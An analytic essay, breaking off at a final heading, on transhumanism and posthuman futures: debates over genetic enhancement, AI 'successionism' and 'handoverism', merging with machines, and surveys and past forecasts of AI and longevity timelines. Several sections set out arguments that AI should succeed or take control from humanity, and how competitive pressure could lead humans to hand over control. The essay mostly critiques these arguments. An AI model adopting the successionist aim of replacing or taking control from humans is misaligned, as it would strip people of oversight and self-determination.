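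For some traits, critics can easily explain why a change in either direction would be bad. Raising or lowering everyone's body temperature by five degrees would be disastrous, because human cells work well only within a narrow temperature range. Nobody has found a similar reason for thinking that an average IQ of 100 is ideal. But the test applies only to the size of change under discussion. Ten extra IQ points might be good even if 125 would be bad, so someone can pass the test and still oppose a posthuman condition.

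### Equal rights and designed children

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that people have equal rights because they share a human nature, which he calls "Factor X". It is a whole made up of reason, language, emotion and moral choice. He fears that if some people acquired a different nature, they might claim greater rights, and the rest would have lost the best argument against that claim.

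Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that "dignity" can mean either the moral status that entitles someone to basic respect or an excellence that people have in different degrees. Western societies have extended full moral status to women and to people of all races, and Bostrom thinks they could extend it to posthumans without taking any from humans. He also expects a continuous range of more and less modified people, which would make a war between two species less likely.

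Bostrom has the stronger argument about what justifies rights. A brilliant surgeon and a person with a severe learning disability have the same rights now, despite their very different abilities. But Fukuyama's fear is partly practical, because equal rights also need working institutions. For example, "one person, one vote" would mean little if a candidate could make a million copies of himself before an election.

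In *The Future of Human Nature*, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that someone whose parents chose her genes might not see herself as the sole author of her own life. She can argue with her parents about how they raised her and reject what they taught her, but she can't reject the genes they chose in the same way. He makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would have agreed to it.

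Bostrom answers that a genetically designed child would have as much choice about her life as if chance had picked her genes, and perhaps more if the changes gave her wider abilities. He seems right about her freedom, but the imbalance of power between designer and designed remains. How much it matters depends on how much parents can control. Choosing the best of ten embryos adds a few IQ points on average and leaves most of the child's traits to chance. Making hundreds of edits towards a parent's ideal would be much closer to what Habermas fears. His objection doesn't apply to adults who change themselves.

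### Would they still understand Shakespeare?

Erik Hoel's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* defends "keeping humanity human" for its own sake. Hoel suggests a "Shakespeare Test", which a future civilization passes if Shakespeare's plays still reflect something of its life and its members can still appreciate them. He would consider it a horror if parents and children, lovers and enemies had changed so much that the plays meant nothing, even if everyone were happy.

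He thinks gene editing could fail the test by making people selfish, and he bases this on a formula from evolutionary biology:

*rb* + *Be* > *c*

Evolution favours an unselfish trait when its benefit to relatives, multiplied by how closely they are related, plus its benefit to the group as a whole is greater than its cost to the individual. Suppose generosity costs 3 and gives a sibling, who shares half the relevant genes, a benefit of 4. The family benefit is then 2, which is less than the cost. If the group also gains 2, the total is 4 and generosity can spread. Hoel expects parents who design a child to ignore the group's benefit and choose cleverness over empathy, or sex appeal over warmth.

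Parents may not be so short-sighted, since warmth also helps a child make friends and find a partner. One commenter on the essay doubted that people with superior genes would despise everyone else, pointing out that members of Mensa, the high-IQ society, don't treat others as subhuman. Another wanted less humanness, saying that humans care more about a small inconvenience today than a catastrophe tomorrow.

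Hoel's case is also inconsistent. He says we can't make moral judgements about civilizations very unlike our own, but then he makes one by calling them horrors.

Hoel is less opposed to posthumans than he first appears. He accepts that people who had eliminated disease or even death might still find Shakespeare relevant, and notes that many characters in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* are immortal. People who had freed themselves from disease or death would be posthuman by Bostrom's definition. Hoel and Bostrom could therefore agree about long life while disagreeing about altering minds.

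### Machines as heirs

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the classic case for replacement in *Mind Children* (1988). He described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would surpass us as children surpass their parents. On this view, replacement could be welcomed because most parents hope their children will do better than they did, and few people consider it a tragedy when one generation takes over from another.

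Comparing AI systems to children leaves out a great deal. Children don't usually take over by preventing their parents from having more children. Each human generation also passes on a way of life along with its knowledge, but an AI system trained on human writing might inherit the knowledge without wanting anything that humans want.

In a 2025 interview, Richard Sutton, who helped found the branch of AI called reinforcement learning, argued that succession, whether to AI or to enhanced humans, is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no single authority decides what humanity does, researchers will work out how intelligence operates, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

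The last step is doubtful. Humans dominate chimpanzees, but the most intelligent humans don't dominate the rest of us, so intelligence is only one source of power. Even if succession were inevitable, it might be bad. Sutton's separate reason for welcoming it is that we can choose to see AI systems as our offspring and be proud of them.

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur, wants people to build a "worthy successor", which he describes as an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future of life. His description appears in a press report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, which also describes a symposium on the idea.

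Sigal Samuel's Vox report *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the same theme. Not everyone there wanted a successor. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, exclaimed that he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, also includes people with milder views. The title of its interview with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the successor as a wiser civilization that uses AI.

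The successionists' best argument is that species shouldn't decide moral worth. If a mind can suffer, love and understand, it doesn't matter whether its parts are cells or chips, and a mind with richer experiences might matter more. This is a reason to care about AI systems as well as humans, but it's a reason to replace humans only if the two can't coexist, or if the duty to create better lives outweighs the claims of people who already exist.

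Whether replacement should be welcomed also depends on whether the successor would experience anything. Hoel argues that an AI system could behave brilliantly with no inner life, so a universe full of such systems would contain nobody. He cites a 2020 survey that asked philosophers about John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a man who doesn't know Chinese produces perfect replies in the language by following rules for manipulating symbols. Fewer than 18% thought that the room understands Chinese. This supports Hoel's claim that intelligent behaviour doesn't guarantee an inner life, but it doesn't show that no machine could be conscious. About 39% of the philosophers surveyed thought, or leaned towards thinking, that some future AI systems would be conscious. With opinion so divided, replacing humanity would risk losing everything of value for a benefit that might not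 exist.

In *The penalty of Adams*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) says evolution suggests that advanced AI wouldn't have to replace humans. Bacteria didn't die out when cells with a nucleus appeared, and mammals have flourished alongside birds and lizards. These examples show that a newer form of life needn't eliminate older ones, but bacteria survived partly because they could live in ways that larger organisms couldn't. Neanderthals, who lived much as our ancestors did, died out, and they would be the more relevant example if AI systems competed with humans for land and energy.

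Samuel calls for a "new humanism" before the successionists win. Pope Leo XIV offered a religious one in May 2026 with *Magnifica Humanitas*. Brookings' *Understanding Pope Leo's AI encyclical* (2026) describes it as a 42,000-word treatise on protecting the human person in the age of AI. *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone* (Wagman, 2026) reports that the Pope wants governments to regulate AI in the service of humanity. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, stood beside him and admitted that AI companies' incentives can conflict with doing the right thing.

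### Is merging a way to survive?

On 1 May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". Torres contrasts this with a 2017 post in which Altman said that humans could either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" or work out how to merge with it. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.

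Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes Altman as arguing that if two species both want to dominate the planet and only one can, they will come into conflict, so it would be better for everyone to be on one team. He assumes that AI will want to dominate and that merging with AI would remove the conflict, although humans have always fought one another despite belonging to the same species.

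Torres calls this outlook "digital eschatology", the belief that the future will and should belong to digital beings. Torres thinks a merger would itself be a form of extinction, because uploaded minds would share memories and personalities until they became one. Digital people could presumably choose to share less, but Hoel gives a reason to take the danger seriously. Cutting the main connection between the halves of a person's brain seems to produce two streams of consciousness, so connecting two people's brains closely enough might turn two streams into one. Doing this to billions of people could look "like the murder of billions".

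Altman's statements conflict only if an uploaded person counts as a replacement. He has said he would love to have his brain uploaded, so he presumably thinks the upload would be him. One reason to doubt this is that a scan might leave the original alive, so that there would be two people and the original would still face death. Replacing a few neurons at a time would avoid this duplication, but philosophers disagree about whether it would preserve the original person.

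### Pressure to change

People may not be able to choose freely whether to change. If a treatment made people noticeably better at their jobs, some would take it and others would follow to avoid falling behind. Parents would worry about their children's prospects, and governments about rival countries. If this is right, the timing of the transition will depend more on when the technology works than on when most people approve of it. Each change could also alter what people want next. For example, a treatment that made people less fearful might make them more willing to accept another.

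Competition is real, but its speed varies enormously. If 1% of people carried edited genes that gave them 10% more descendants per generation than everyone else, carriers would make up half the population after about 48 generations, or 1,200 years. Digital workers who started as 1% of the workforce and doubled every month would equal the number of human workers in under seven months. Most competitive pressure would act at a speed between these extremes, because people can copy a successful neighbour without waiting for a new generation.

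People who refuse enhancement could also fall behind at work and still grow in number. The Amish refuse many modern technologies, yet their population doubles about every twenty years because they have large families. And if everyone gains the same advantage, nobody gets ahead. When all the spectators at a concert stand up, they see no better than before and are less comfortable. That is why sports bodies ban drugs that many athletes would otherwise feel forced to take. Similar bans on enhancement would be harder to enforce across countries, especially if the enhancements also made people more productive.

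The strongest pressure may be to hand work over to AI instead. In *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but gives his own views, imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate and manufacture better than humans who use AI. If human managers only slow the company down, they have a strong incentive to step aside. When this happens across the economy, humans lose control of it without anyone having chosen to replace them. Enhancing the managers would help only if it made them better than the AI systems.

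Some people now call the plan to let AI take charge "handoverism". In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that most AI companies know the public doesn't want this but have no better plan, and that the only good alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks humans could stay in control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Mowshowitz also quotes an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that top executives oppose the view, common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give up some decisions to superintelligent AI. He treats the story largely as OpenAI's account of a competitor.

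Hoel proposes that humans respond to competition by organising, like workers in a union. A union can resist only if most workers join. If Ball is right about the incentives, the companies that gain most from stepping aside would be the hardest to recruit.

### Critics of the whole picture

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group transhumanism with related beliefs, including belief in a coming singularity, under the acronym TESCREAL. In their view, these beliefs serve the interests of powerful people in Silicon Valley. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. The label can hide disagreements, since it covers both people who want to build superhuman AI quickly and people who want to stop them.

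Torres asks who would own the computers that digital people ran on and who could afford to join them. These practical questions don't depend on the label. Torres expects the rich to leave everyone else behind. That is a guess, but the questions would matter even if everyone involved had good motives.

Torres's evidence that the merger has already begun is weaker. In a class of 350 students, two-thirds raised their hands to say they knew a classmate who had used a chatbot to write an entire assignment, but they could all have been thinking of the same student.

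In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker dismisses superintelligent AI and large settlements in space as fantasies that serve billionaires. He argues that humanity's greatest problems are social and writes, "Technology can't heal the world. We have to do that ourselves."

Ćirković, who is sympathetic to transhumanism, accuses Becker of contradicting himself by treating superintelligence as both impossible and so dangerous that governments must stop companies from building it. Those claims would conflict, but Becker doesn't need to make both. A company that promised a perpetual motion machine could ruin its investors and use up a great deal of steel without ever building one, and Becker can consistently object to the money, energy and influence that go into pursuing superintelligence on similar grounds. But unless he has shown that superintelligence is impossible,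 he can't also dismiss people who worry about what it would do if it worked.

Becker and Ćirković also disagree about settling space. Becker says that if an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs were on its way, people would be safer on Earth than in the Mars base Elon Musk wants to build, because the colonists would die without supplies from Earth. Ćirković replies that a settlement would depend on Earth only at first. A Mars settlement may well still need those supplies in 2050 but no longer need them by 2500.

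### Politics and probability

Beliefs about timing affect what each side wants done now. A bioconservative who expects designed children within a decade, rather than in 300 years, has reason to demand a ban today instead of leaving the question to later generations. A transhumanist who thinks treatments for ageing are close may want faster drug trials, because more people will die with each year of delay. If Faggella thought an AI successor was centuries away, he would have little reason to hold symposiums on choosing one now.

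People have a reason to exaggerate how soon humans will become posthuman, because saying it will happen soon helps to raise money and to recruit people to oppose it. Torres suspects that talk of inevitability persuades people to leave AI to the companies already building it. Yet Torres also warns that every step towards a digital future will make it harder to turn back, which makes the danger sound close.

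A forecast can be true even if the forecaster has a motive for making it. Kurzweil may want to live forever and still be right about a drug. A bad outcome is also no less likely for being bad. Someone could think a posthuman world would be wonderful and give it a 5% chance, or think it would be a catastrophe and give it a 90% chance.

People's wishes affect the probability that humans will become posthuman only through what people do. If voters in every major country opposed gene editing and their governments enforced a ban, that would be evidence that this would happen later. To estimate the delay, a forecaster would need to know how many people wanted the ban and how much power they had, but not whether they were right to want it.

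## What do experts and the public expect?

No pollster seems to have asked a large sample of people when humans will become posthuman, in Bostrom's sense or any other. Pollsters have instead asked about AI, particular treatments and implants, and how far AI will change what it is like to be human. Many of the best-known surveys also rely on volunteers, and people who find a subject exciting are more likely to answer questions about it.

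### Being human in 2035

Researchers at Elon University came closest to asking experts how soon and how radically humans will become posthuman. They invited more than 2,000 technology specialists to say how much AI would change people's capacities and behaviour by 2035. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035* reports that 301 took part and about 250 answered each question. Some 38% expected "deep and meaningful change", and another 23% expected "fundamental, revolutionary change". Only 8% expected minor change or none.

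The Elon researchers call this canvass "nonscientific" because the specialists chose whether to reply and could pass the link to friends. In July 2025 the same team put the questions to a random sample of 1,005 American adults, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Of these, 52% expected deep or revolutionary change, compared with 61% of the specialists (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2025). So the assumption in Cowen's column that the public expects life to go on as before looks wrong, at least for the United States.

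Few of these people can have been thinking of posthumans, since the questions were about the effects of using AI. Many of the changes people expected were losses. The specialists foresaw more harm than good for nine of the twelve listed traits, including empathy and the willingness to think deeply. They were more hopeful about curiosity, decision-making and creativity. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part III*, the computer scientist Jonathan Grudin worries that people who work mechanically on assigned tasks will prosper and that humans may become "drones", while Ray Schroeder, a retired university administrator, expects AI to make people less selfish. These would be deep changes, but they wouldn't give anyone a healthspan or an intellect beyond the present human range.

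Opinion has remained pessimistic. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *2026 U.S. Survey* (2026), nearly two-thirds of American adults said AI was likely to undermine people's sense of purpose, their agency and their thinking.

### Dates for machines and dates for people

Most surveys that ask for dates are about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. The public's answers are weighted to match the American population, though many of these participants are keen volunteers from earlier studies. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive, under a demanding definition. A commercial system would have to beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the desk work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more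 than five times the cost of human labour. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed a much larger number of AI researchers in 2023. It wrote to people who had published at leading conferences, and the 2,778 who replied were a self-selected sample.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people when a computer would first have subjective experience and a capacity for wellbeing at least roughly equal to a human's. The respondents included philosophers, AI researchers and 18 specialists in digital minds. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

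Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who enters one. By October 2025, 173 people had answered its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019). Only 18 had answered *When will the first person reach 150 years of age?* (2024) by August 2025, so its median forecast could easily move by decades.

| Event | Who answered | Median date |
|---|---|---|
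| General AI that passes a fixed set of tests | Metaculus users, July 2026 | 2032 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| AGI, if it comes before 2100 | FRI superforecasters | 2047 |
| AGI, if it comes before 2100 | FRI experts | 2050 |
| A computer with subjective experience | Caviola and Saad's experts | 2050 |
| Emulation of a human brain | Metaculus users | 2073 |
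| Emulation of a human brain | Neuroscientists, 2025 | 2125 |
| First person to reach 150 | Metaculus users | 2134 |

The dates for machines fall around the middle of the century or earlier, much sooner than those for changed humans. FRI's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which makes them look earlier than they are. If the experts give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. It reaches 50% in the late 2050s, close to Karnofsky's even odds of transformative AI by 2060. Combining medians this way is rough, but it suggests that Karnofsky's view, which he expected people to find too wild, is now fairly ordinary among people who follow AI.

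The AI Impacts date varies with the wording of the question and from one survey to the next. The median was 2047 for machines that could do every *task*, but 2116 for machines that could do every *occupation*. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In the previous survey, only a year earlier, the date for tasks was 2060.

Experts in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a median chance of 20% that a digital mind will exist by 2030, 65% by 2100 and 73% at any time. Nearly 90% of the probability that digital minds will ever exist falls in this century, so these experts see the main question as whether they will exist at all rather than how long they will take. Assuming that the first one arrives by 2040, they expect digital minds to match the combined capacity for wellbeing of a billion humans within five years. Caviola and Saad also cite a larger study in which AI researchers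 and the American public gave the same median date, 2050, for AI with subjective experience, which lends little support to the claim that such minds will arrive sooner than the public thinks.

These would be new minds, and most respondents expect the first to come from machine learning. Metaculus users gave emulation, which would copy a human mind, a 1% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. On Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, 49 forecasters put the chance at 1.5%. They also expected an hour of the first emulation's experience to cost about $7,600, far more than the $1 an hour at which Hanson's ems compete with each other. Some neuroscientists have become more hopeful. Muir (2026), in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, writes for the Allen Institute that human emulation "might happen in our lifetime". For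 someone aged 30, that means until about 2080, which is after the Metaculus date but before the one in the neuroscientists' survey.

FRI also asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is comparable to agriculture, and level 10 to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Superforecasters gave similar answers, while the public expected AI to be less important. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The experts' 11% chance of level 10 within 14 years is the closest thing in these surveys to a forecast of an early transition, but it is a forecast about AI, and a level-10 technology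 might not change human bodies or brains.

### How long will people live?

In June and July 2026 the panel forecast American life expectancy, which is now 79. The median expert expects it to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 95 if that progress is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

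The higher figure is surprisingly modest. The risk of death doubles with about every eight years of age, so adding 16 years means cutting the risk at every age by roughly three-quarters. Spread over the rest of the century, that is a fall of 1.9% a year, which is at the upper end of what rich countries have achieved at older ages without such AI. It doesn't require ageing to slow. Amodei, by contrast, thinks powerful AI might double the human lifespan to 150. Either the experts don't believe AI will speed up medicine very much, or they think its discoveries will take a long time to reach patients. Many of them wrote that the gains would be uneven across income groups.

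They are similarly restrained about growth and happiness. If AI progress is rapid, they expect advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Both figures are well below Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth. They expect people around the world to rate their lives at about 5.5 out of 10 in 2040, almost the same as now. So these experts lean towards Altman's view that life could feel fairly ordinary after a great deal of AI progress.

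Forecasts of the longest human lifespan are bolder. A statistical study described in the World Economic Forum's *Would you like to live to 130?* (2021) found that someone will almost certainly beat Jeanne Calment's record of 122 this century, probably by living to between 125 and 132. On Metaculus' *What will be the longest verified human lifespan on record* (2018), 151 forecasters gave a median of 125 for the record in 2050.

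That last figure looks too high. A smaller group on the same site expects nobody to reach 120 again until 2038. About half of people over 110 die each year, so a person who turned 120 in 2038 would have about a 3% chance of reaching 125. About 22 people would have to turn 120 by the end of 2044 for there to be a 50% chance that someone reaches 125 by 2050.

Metaculus users also give a 25% chance that someone born before 2001 will live to 150. Two researchers bet on almost the same question in 2000, as Briefly's *Could humans live to 150?* describes. Steven Austad bet that the first person to reach 150 was already alive, and S. Jay Olshansky bet against it. The Metaculus forecast implies that Olshansky is more likely to win, but its users still take seriously the possibility of a life 28 years longer than any on record.

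### Expecting it and wanting it

People can expect a technology to become common without wanting it for themselves. In 2016, the Pew Research Center surveyed a random sample of 4,726 American adults, and 54% thought computer chips would routinely be embedded in human bodies by 2066. Only 32% said they would want a chip in their own brain to improve their concentration and thinking.

In a 2013 Pew survey of 2,012 adults, 38% said they would want medical treatment that let them live to 120 or beyond, and 56% said they wouldn't. Only 25% thought the average American would be living to 120 by 2050. Two-thirds believed most other people would want the treatment, so many of those who would decline it thought they were in the minority.

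Pew surveyed 10,260 Americans about enhancement again in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. This time 20% wanted a brain chip for themselves, though the wording had changed since 2016. Only 13% thought widespread use of the chips would be a good idea for society, while 56% thought it would be a bad one. Opinion was evenly split on editing a baby's genes to reduce the risk of serious disease, with 30% on each side and 39% unsure. In a 2018 Pew survey, 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to change an unborn baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but only 19% thought so if the aim was higher intelligence. Respondents in India were much more supportive of editing for intelligence in the international survey that Visscher and colleagues cite, so American polls are a poor guide to what parents elsewhere would choose.

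More recent polls are mostly about AI. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021, and that 71% expected it to lead to fewer U.S. jobs over the next 20 years. In Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 53% said AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% said it would make them better. Many respondents strongly expect change and want to avoid much of it.

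Health is the main exception. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*, curing disease ranked first among hopes for AI in a YouGov poll of nearly 52,000 Americans, commissioned by Anthropic. People might therefore resist a treatment for ageing much less than a brain chip if they saw it as a cure for disease, even though the treatment could take them further beyond the present human range.

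### Do people underestimate change?

For most of history people expected hardly any material change. Bostrom takes this point from the economist Robert Heilbroner, who divided past views of the future into three phases. Until about 1700, nearly everyone imagined a future with the same tools, poverty and kinds of work. Rulers dreamed of conquest or feared ruin, but Heilbroner found no sign in the earliest written records that they imagined a change in how anyone lived. From the eighteenth century, people in industrial countries began to expect science to improve their lives. After the Second World War, they increasingly saw change as a threat as well as a promise.

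The Elon answers belong to this third phase, since half the specialists expected changes for better and worse in about equal measure. Predicting radical material change in 1600 meant contradicting almost everybody, but people who predict it now mostly disagree with others about how fast it will come and what kind it will be.

Psychologists have found reasons to think that people still expect too little change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described the "end-of-history illusion" in *Science* in 2013, after studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change over the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than those ten years younger predicted, so 40-year-olds, for example, remembered more than 30-year-olds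 expected. In one study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

The 40-year-olds may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and his colleagues compared their personality results with a separate study that had tested one group of adults twice, about ten years apart, and concluded that the gap between predicted and reported change came at least partly from mistaken predictions. Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura reported in 2022 that the illusion was weaker among Japanese than among American participants, partly because the Americans thought they had changed more in the past. These experiments concern people's predictions about their own tastes and character, and someone who gets those wrong might still be right about when doctors will slow ageing.

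Exponential growth bias is more relevant to technology. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict it five years later. If the pattern continued, the index would reach about 22,000. Two-thirds of the participants predicted less than a tenth of that. Later work suggests that the error depends heavily on how the growth is presented. In an experiment during the Covid pandemic, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people judged the spread of a disease much better when told how long cases took to double than when told the daily growth rate.

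FRI's panel may be a current example. METR measures AI systems by the longest tasks they can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a human would need. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest task at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours, a doubling in about eight months. At that pace AI would reach eight-hour tasks around the end of 2027, but the public's median forecast for that milestone was 2037. Experts predicted 2030 and superforecasters 2028, which are also later than their short-term forecasts would imply.

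This may not be a bias. The correct answer in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiment assumed that growth would continue, but real growth often levels off. Von Foerster's curve for world population failed because it didn't level off. The panellists could reasonably expect long tasks to pose difficulties for AI that short ones don't, but only an abrupt slowdown would justify the public's date. In May, before the survey closed, METR added an Anthropic model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the public's forecast for December was already too low.

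### Too slow on AI, too hopeful about bodies

Experts have made the same mistake about AI. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A commenter pointed out that the model had solved only five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had between them already solved three, so the jump was smaller than it looked.

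Evidence beyond those 15 problems comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament for which FRI convened 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Both groups underestimated progress on three other AI tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, of the gold-medal performance it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. These errors make the panel's dates for AGI look more likely to be too late than too early. They don't show that AGI will come earlier than the panel thinks, because doing well on tests is easier than replacing a profession.

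Nobody has kept a comparable record of forecasts about biology, but the limited evidence suggests that people, by contrast, expect too much. In 2013, a quarter of Americans expected the average lifespan to reach 120 by 2050; ten years later, life expectancy was 79. Metaculus users probably overestimate how long the oldest people will live. Olshansky says that he and his colleagues forecast in 1990 that gains in life expectancy would slow, and his later study of the longest-lived countries found that they had. FRI's experts may be the exception, since they forecast little more from medicine in a world of rapid AI progress than it has already achieved.

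The two kinds of error could interact. On Metaculus' *Will artificial superintelligence precede the achievement of longevity escape velocity*, 135 forecasters gave a median chance of 90% that superintelligence would come first. If they are right about the order, and AI keeps arriving ahead of schedule, very long lives could come sooner than even people who have so far been too hopeful about medicine predict.

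## How have earlier predictions turned out?

People have been predicting when posthuman technologies will arrive for about a century, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Several reviewers have scored long lists of old predictions. Their methods differ so much that the scores for Ray Kurzweil's predictions alone range from 3% to 94%.

### Altered bodies

The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane was one of the first to attach dates to changes in human biology. His book *Daedalus* (1924) includes an imaginary essay by a student of the future, who explains that scientists grew the first child outside the womb in 1951 and that, by the student's time, women give birth to fewer than 30% of British children. No one has yet grown a child outside the womb. Louise Brown, born in 1978, was the first person conceived in a laboratory dish, but her mother carried her through an ordinary pregnancy.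 If a date in a story can fairly be treated as a prediction, Haldane was 27 years early about conception and at least 75 years early about pregnancy.

Other writers avoided the problem by giving no date. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined people living in their natural bodies for 60 to 120 years and then having their brains moved into machines. Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, argued in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964) that people should have their bodies frozen at death so that future doctors could revive them. Companies have since frozen several hundred people and revived none. This doesn't refute Ettinger, because he set no date for revival.

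In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate the accuracy of each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45% counted as accurate.

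The four predictions with the best ratings were all about computers, communications or lasers. Two of the four with the worst ratings were about human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years. The list also included a substantial rise in life expectancy, with slower ageing and limited rejuvenation. American life expectancy did rise by about six years between 1967 and 2000, but nobody had become biologically younger. Kahn and Wiener put lifespans well over 150 and a major modification of the human species among ten possibilities that they didn't expect by 2000, "or perhaps ever".

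Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on the main list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that many to come true. His evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would have accepted odds between five to one against and five to one in favour. Five to one in favour is a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list were more likely than that. If Muehlhauser is right, they were grossly overconfident. He is less sure how good a score of 45% is, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 items.

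### Superhuman machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good wrote that someone would more likely than not build a machine within the twentieth century that could far surpass the cleverest person at every kind of mental work. Nobody had come close by the end of 2000. One miss doesn't prove that his estimate was unreasonable, since about 45% of events given a 55% chance should fail to happen.

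The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a bolder forecast at a NASA symposium in March 1993. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* quotes him as saying that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly thereafter, the human era will be ended". Charles Platt, another writer, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Vinge replied that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

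In the version of the essay titled *Technological Singularity*, he adds three possible routes besides AI: a large computer network might "wake up", people might connect so closely with computers that they become superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect directly.

Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that the singularity would come in 2045. By then, he wrote, machine intelligence would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. Nobody can check that prediction yet, but he has made well over a hundred others with earlier dates.

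### Grading Kurzweil

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil says he began studying rates of technological change because so many technology businesses fail through bad timing. In one review of his own predictions, he judged 102 out of 108 correct (94%), and in another, 127 out of 147 (86%).

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised an independent check, which he reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements, and allowed them until 2011 to come true. Nine volunteers rated as many statements as they liked. Of their ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". For a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30% and 57%. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable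 forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

Kurzweil's predictions for twenty years ahead were much less accurate than those for ten. In 2020 Armstrong published ratings by 34 volunteers of 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12% of the ratings were "true" and 12% "weakly true", against 52% "false" and 15% "weakly false". The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated false. These were about virtual reality, including an artificial sense of touch so convincing that people often preferred virtual sex to the real thing. The highest-rated statement was that an underclass would still exist.

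Dan Luu, a software engineer who reviewed the record of several futurists in 2022, objects to the 12% figure because it counts votes rather than predictions. If each statement gets the average of its ratings, only three of the 105, or 3%, are rated "true". But averaging also cuts the share rated "false" from 52% to 30%, because a few dissenting votes can pull an average towards the middle. Kurzweil's record looks poor by either method, and Luu's also makes his predictions look vague.

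### One prediction, several scores

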